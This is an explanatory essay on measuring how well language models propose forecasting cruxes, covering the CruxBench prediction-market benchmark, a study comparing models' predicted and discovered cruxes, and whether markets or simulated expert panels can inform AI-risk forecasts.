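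Language models can propose far more questions than interviewers can collect, so the main difficulty becomes telling good questions from bad ones. Two studies from the autumn of 2026, neither about AI risk, tried to measure how well models find cruxes. In September, Dai and colleagues, a team from the University of Chicago and FRI, released CruxBench, which scores a model's question by how much a prediction market moved when the answer came out. In October, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) compared the cruxes that models named in advance with the points on which their forecasts actually differed.

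### How CruxBench scores a question

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 24 cents means roughly a 24% chance. Dai and colleagues used resolved questions from one such market, Polymarket, as their ultimate questions. They started with 108,101 questions and removed those about sports, cryptocurrency or weather, those with little trading, and near-duplicates. They also dropped any period in which the price stayed within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. This left 293 questions.

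For each one, the procedure was:

1. The researchers picked a window of up to 30 days at random and gave a model up to ten news articles from before it, with no web search. The model proposed one yes-or-no question that should resolve within the window.
2. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched the news for the answer and the time it became public. Another, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the times, so that questions settled by the same event got the same timestamp.
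3. The researchers took the average market price of the ultimate question over the 24 hours before that time and the 24 hours after it.
4. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two prices, the same formula FRI uses for value of information (VOI), and averaged it over all 293 questions to get the model's score.

A question the resolver couldn't settle scored zero, so models gained nothing by being vague. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the resolver on both the answer and the date 92.6% of the time.

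The instructions given to the models described an ideal crux as one that brings two disagreeing forecasters closer together. The score measures VOI instead, and a question with a high VOI can also widen a disagreement.

### Why one observed answer is enough

VOI depends on what people would believe after a yes and what they would believe after a no, but a market shows only one of these. If the police arrest a suspect, nobody finds out what the price would have been without the arrest. Dai and colleagues can therefore estimate only the average VOI of many cruxes, not the VOI of any single one.

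In the earlier example, a forecaster at 20% has a 35% chance of moving to 28% and otherwise moves to 15.7%. The divergence is 0.0265 bits after a yes and 0.0088 bits after a no, and the VOI is 0.0150 bits. Whichever answer arrives, the recorded divergence will differ from this crux's VOI. But out of 100 similar cruxes, about 35 would record the higher number and 65 the lower one, and their average would be 0.0150 bits.

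The general proof is short. If the price moves from p to p′, the divergence can be written as

KL = H(p) − H(p′) − (p′ − p) × log(p/(1 − p))

The last term averages to zero because, by the averaging rule, nobody can expect the price to move in a particular direction. That leaves the entropy before the answer minus the expected entropy after it, which is VOI. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average, however noisy each observation is.

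Averaging the fall in entropy would also be unbiased, but it can give odd results in small samples. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%, the fall in entropy is −0.531 bits, which is negative even though the news was informative, while the divergence is +0.737 bits. The divergence gave the less variable estimate in 78 of 121 simulated settings.

With the entropy version, no model does significantly better than chance. GPT-5.4 drops from third place to sixth, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model by the main measure, rises to fourth. Because both versions estimate the same quantity, these differences suggest that 293 questions are too few to rank the models reliably.

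### What the method takes for granted

The proof requires prices to behave like coherent beliefs. Dai and colleagues tested part of this on 2,088 price changes and found that prices didn't drift predictably. Whatever the price was before an answer, the average price afterward was within about one percentage point of it.

The assumption about attribution is harder to defend, because the method attributes every price movement over those two days to the crux, including movements caused by unrelated news and ordinary trading noise. Since the divergence is never negative, noise can only raise the score. The researchers therefore calculated what a crux would score if its answer arrived at a random hour in the window, and compared the models with that baseline.

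The method also measures the value of an answer just before it arrives, whereas FRI measures it from the day someone makes the forecast. The difference is large for events that don't happen. About 64% of the cruxes resolved no because the window closed. By then traders had seen nothing happen for weeks, so they learned little from the deadline passing. An answer that would have been informative at the start of the month could score almost nothing at the end.

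This would be a serious drawback for questions about AI risk. The most convergent question in FRI's 2023 study, about AI that can replicate itself and evade deactivation, got most of its value from the chance that evaluators would not find such abilities. If people are reassured gradually over seven years, very little of that change will happen in the two days around the deadline.

### How well the models did

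| Source of cruxes | Average VOI (bits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
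| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing, and the significance tests weren't corrected for comparing eight models. The best score is about the same as the VOI of the example above, in which a yes would move a forecast from 20% to 28%. The hindsight figure uses the largest price movement in each window. No model could reach it, because some of those movements were noise or complete surprises, but it suggests that models could improve a lot.

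More capable models found better cruxes. Their scores had a correlation of 0.90 with an index of general capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. This is somewhat encouraging, because general capability doesn't guarantee skill at choosing questions. *QuestBench* (Li et al., 2025) found that models often failed to pick the right clarifying question for a problem with a missing fact, even when they could solve the complete version. On logic and planning problems, they chose correctly only 40–50% of the time.

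Dai and colleagues used only models with a training cutoff or release date before September 2025, to keep the answers out of the models' training data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released more capable models. If the correlation holds, the newer models would probably beat random timing by more, though eight data points are too few to estimate how much more.

The researchers also tested whether the cruxes helped other models forecast. They asked three other models to forecast each ultimate question, first without help and then with one crux and its eventual answer. They measured accuracy by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes improved the score from 0.198 to 0.176.

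These forecasters had been told a fact from the future, so the test shows that the answers were relevant to the outcome. It does not show that a list of unanswered questions would have helped. Even with this information, the forecasters did much worse than the median market price, which scored 0.116.

A crux can also move a market without helping a forecaster much. GPT-5.4 ranked third on VOI, but its cruxes improved the other models' forecasts only modestly. Many of its high-scoring questions were about announcements or statements of intent. Traders reacted to these, but they were weaker evidence of what would eventually happen.

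Another check in the paper looks worse for the models. Across all eight models, the cruxes resolved yes 32.4% of the time when the answer to the ultimate question was yes and 29.5% of the time when it was no, a difference that could easily be chance. For the three best models, the difference was 11 or 12 percentage points. The comparison probably understates how informative the cruxes were, because a yes on a good crux can also make the ultimate event less likely, and such cruxes cancel out the others.

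### How wording decided a crux's score

In October 2025, thieves stole crown jewels from the Louvre. One of the ultimate questions was whether any of the jewels would be returned by December 31. On October 25, French authorities announced two arrests, and the question's price rose from about 24% to 43%.

| Question proposed | Models | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Will the authorities identify, arrest or charge a suspect? (several versions) | Five, including Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.135 |
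| Will a suspect be arrested *and* charged? | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.002 |
| Will any jewels be recovered? | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0002 |
| Will any jewels appear on the public market? | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0002 |

DeepSeek's crux scored about a sixtieth as much as the others because it had one extra condition, that formal charges be filed. The charges came four days after the arrests, when the price had already adjusted.

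For someone choosing a question on October 21, the two versions would have been almost equally useful. An arrest usually leads to a charge, so either answer would have shown whether the investigation was making progress. CruxBench scores them very differently because it rewards the first public sign of progress. This is reasonable if you want an early warning, but it is a poor measure of how informative the full answer would be.

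Loosely worded questions can also score well. Another ultimate question was whether the K-pop group NewJeans, then in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4 generated a carefully worded question about formal talks to restart group activities, while Llama 3.3 70B's was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. Both scored 0.502 bits because the same announcement settled both. Gemini's question, which required the announcement of a specific activity such as a concert or a music release, scored 0.0007 bits.

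When two very similar cruxes both included a numerical threshold, the numbers differed 84% of the time, and 24% of very similar pairs resolved differently. FRI had a similar experience with its two versions of the question about AI policies. An automated search could at least try dozens of wordings for each idea, which no team of interviewers would have time to do.

Models are already good at writing resolvable questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models search the web, draft questions, add resolution criteria, and reject most of the drafts, keeping 1,499 of 14,073. Judging by a sample of 100, about 4% of the finished questions were impossible to resolve properly, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, and the automated resolver was right about 95% of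 the time.

Breaking the questions into subquestions also improved the system's forecasts slightly, from a Brier score of 0.141 to 0.132. But the questions were mostly about current affairs and resolved within three months. A question about whether AI has "sought power" by 2030 is much harder to define, and Bosse and colleagues didn't test anything like it.

### Can a model predict its own cruxes?

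Reber and colleagues define a crux differently from FRI. They run a model on the same forecasting question many times and count a factual point as a crux if the runs take different sides on it and a different answer could have changed the conclusion. In one of their examples, the question is whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy, and a crux could be how much a rival's recent bankruptcy matters, if the runs differ over it. The airline's cash isn't a crux if every run makes the same assumption about it, however important it is.

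They compared three ways of finding these points:

- ask a model in advance what the cruxes will be
- extract them from the reasoning in one finished run
- compare every pair of runs and list the facts on which they differ

The researchers used the comparison of many runs as the standard for judging the other two. Their data covered 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, with nine runs per game, and 15 events from Metaculus, with 29 or 30 runs each. The basketball runs all used the same set of scouting reports, while each Metaculus run did its own web searches.

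To compare two lists, they took up to 25 cruxes from each, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and calculated the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and recalculated the share.

| Events | Cruxes compared with those from many runs | Overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
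| Basketball | From one run | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus | Named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus | From one run | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes that models named in advance therefore matched the ones found afterward less often than they would under a random shuffle. The shuffle shows how much the lists would overlap if both methods drew from the same pool of cruxes, so the result means that the two methods produce systematically different questions. It doesn't mean that the models' predictions are worse than random questions, because shuffling doesn't simulate someone guessing questions at random.

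Reading a single run was much better. On the Metaculus events, the cruxes from one run were about as close to the full list as a random sample would be. In basketball, they covered only 28.6% of the cruxes from many runs, compared with 37.8% for a random sample of the same length.

### Objections to the result

The lists might differ only because predictions are vaguer than findings. In basketball, 91% of the cruxes found afterward included a specific value, such as a turnover rate, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions, the gap between the overlap and the shuffled figure narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the shuffled figure fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%, so the predictions had become more specific without becoming more accurate.

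Variety among the cruxes from many runs does not seem to explain why the predicted and discovered lists overlapped so little. When the researchers split those cruxes in half at random, the two halves overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and discovered lists did. The gap also remained in the 29 games where the runs disagreed about the winner, and it was in the same direction with three other models.

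Other objections remain. On the Metaculus events, the model making the predictions saw only the text of the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches, so the model could hardly have named facts that those searches turned up. There were only 15 events, and a second set of predictions changed the size of the gap by about ten points. Another model decided which cruxes matched, and the researchers chose its instructions by comparing its decisions with a language model's judgments rather than people's.

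The most important objection is that the test counts every crux equally. A model that predicted the two facts that mattered but missed 20 that hardly affected the forecast would still score badly. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting each crux by its value of information, but have not yet done so.

Their examples make this a real concern. One of the cruxes from many runs was that Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on March 7. This was already on record, and it may have become a crux only because one scouting report mentioned it and another didn't. FRI would not count it as a crux, since anyone could look it up before forecasting.

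The study is therefore a good reason not to rely on a model's advance account of what its forecast will depend on. It is much weaker evidence about whether models can suggest future events worth watching, since a model could do that well even if it were poor at predicting its own inconsistencies.

### No market for extinction

CruxBench can't score cruxes for AI extinction by 2100, because there is no liquid market on that question. Traders could never collect on a correct bet on extinction, and they would have to tie up money for decades to bet on survival. Even if there were such a market, its price would probably be too low for the benchmark. Dai and colleagues excluded periods in which the price never rose above 10%, and the experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 3%.

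Metaculus doesn't depend on payouts, so its extinction forecasts could be used in place of a market price. But its AI-risk series has only four cruxes, and CruxBench's method relies on averaging over hundreds of unrelated questions. With one ultimate question and a few answers, it's impossible to know whether the observed changes in the forecast are typical of those that other answers would have caused.

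Financial markets may offer the nearest substitute. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, especially for releases that were good news about the rate of AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast. Investors therefore seem to learn something about the long run from near-term AI events.

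Yields can't show whether investors are becoming more hopeful or more afraid, though. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains that, in theory, long-term real interest rates should rise if people expect either abundance or extinction, since both reduce the reason to save. The yields fell instead, which makes them even harder to interpret as a forecast of catastrophe.

Researchers could still apply the method to nearer-term questions about AI that have active markets, such as whether a government will pass a particular law. That would show which events change expectations about the law. But people would have to judge what the law meant for the risk of extinction.

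### A price hides the disagreement

Even a perfect prediction market on extinction would not identify the cruxes FRI is looking for, because a price combines everyone's views into one number. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, a new law moves one from 10% to 5% and the other from 10% to 15%. A price that averaged their views would stay at 10%, so the law would score zero.

FRI's participants were split over whether economic growth above 15% a year would mean more risk or less, so a market made up of those 22 people might barely have reacted to the answer to the growth question.

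Calculating the value of discrimination (VOD) requires forecasts from identifiable people on both sides, made before and after the answer is known. This is possible in principle because some platforms record individual forecasts, but a price history alone is not enough.

### Different runs are not different people

The runs in Reber and colleagues' study differed because of randomness in the model's output and differences in the scouting reports or search results used. Skeptics and concerned participants differ in expertise, in what they count as evidence, and in whether they expect the world to change quickly. Running one model 30 times might show where its reasoning is unstable, but there is no particular reason to expect people to disagree about AI at those same points.

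A model could instead play the parts of different experts, and several projects have tried this for narrower AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a Delphi study, in which experts discuss and revise their estimates, alongside a simulated version with "LLM experts." Both groups estimated how much AI would change each step of a harmful scenario.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared human and simulated experts on a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but they varied less than the humans' did. This is a serious flaw for finding where people disagree, though it may be acceptable for estimating the average. The simulated estimates also sometimes implied that a more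 capable AI would pose less risk, while the human estimates rose steadily with capability.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests panels of language models mainly on AI-assisted cyberattacks, where benchmarks and earlier studies of human experts are available for comparison. One advantage is that an analyst can remove a piece of evidence, run the panel again, and see how much the estimate changes. This is close to a search for cruxes. For example, an analyst could tell the panel that evaluators had found AI able to evade deactivation, and record the new estimate of the risk.

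Repeating this for thousands of possible events would give a VOI for each one. But the model would then be making the conditional forecasts, and nobody could check them against the outcome any sooner than they can check people's forecasts. Dai and colleagues say they have no principled way to estimate these probabilities, so they report only averages over many cruxes.

*Scalable Delphi* and the ransomware study also deal with harms that people can break into well-understood steps. Forecasters don't agree on the steps that would lead to extinction, so there is no comparable model for simulated experts to fill in. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says simulated experts are worth considering because human experts are scarce and expensive. It also warns that language models can be unreliable when they supply the starting probabilities for a risk model, and recommends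 using them in a structured process like the one for human experts.

Giving these tools real arguments would be more promising. Reber and colleagues' method of comparing pairs doesn't require both texts to come from a model. Researchers could use it to compare the written explanations of FRI's 11 skeptics with those of its 11 concerned participants, and have a model list the factual claims on which each of the 121 pairs differed. Koçak and colleagues did something similar with podcast guests, though they looked for sources of disagreement rather than questions with a date. A model could then turn the most common differences into questions that resolve by 2030, each worded several ways, and the participants could say how each answer would change their forecasts.
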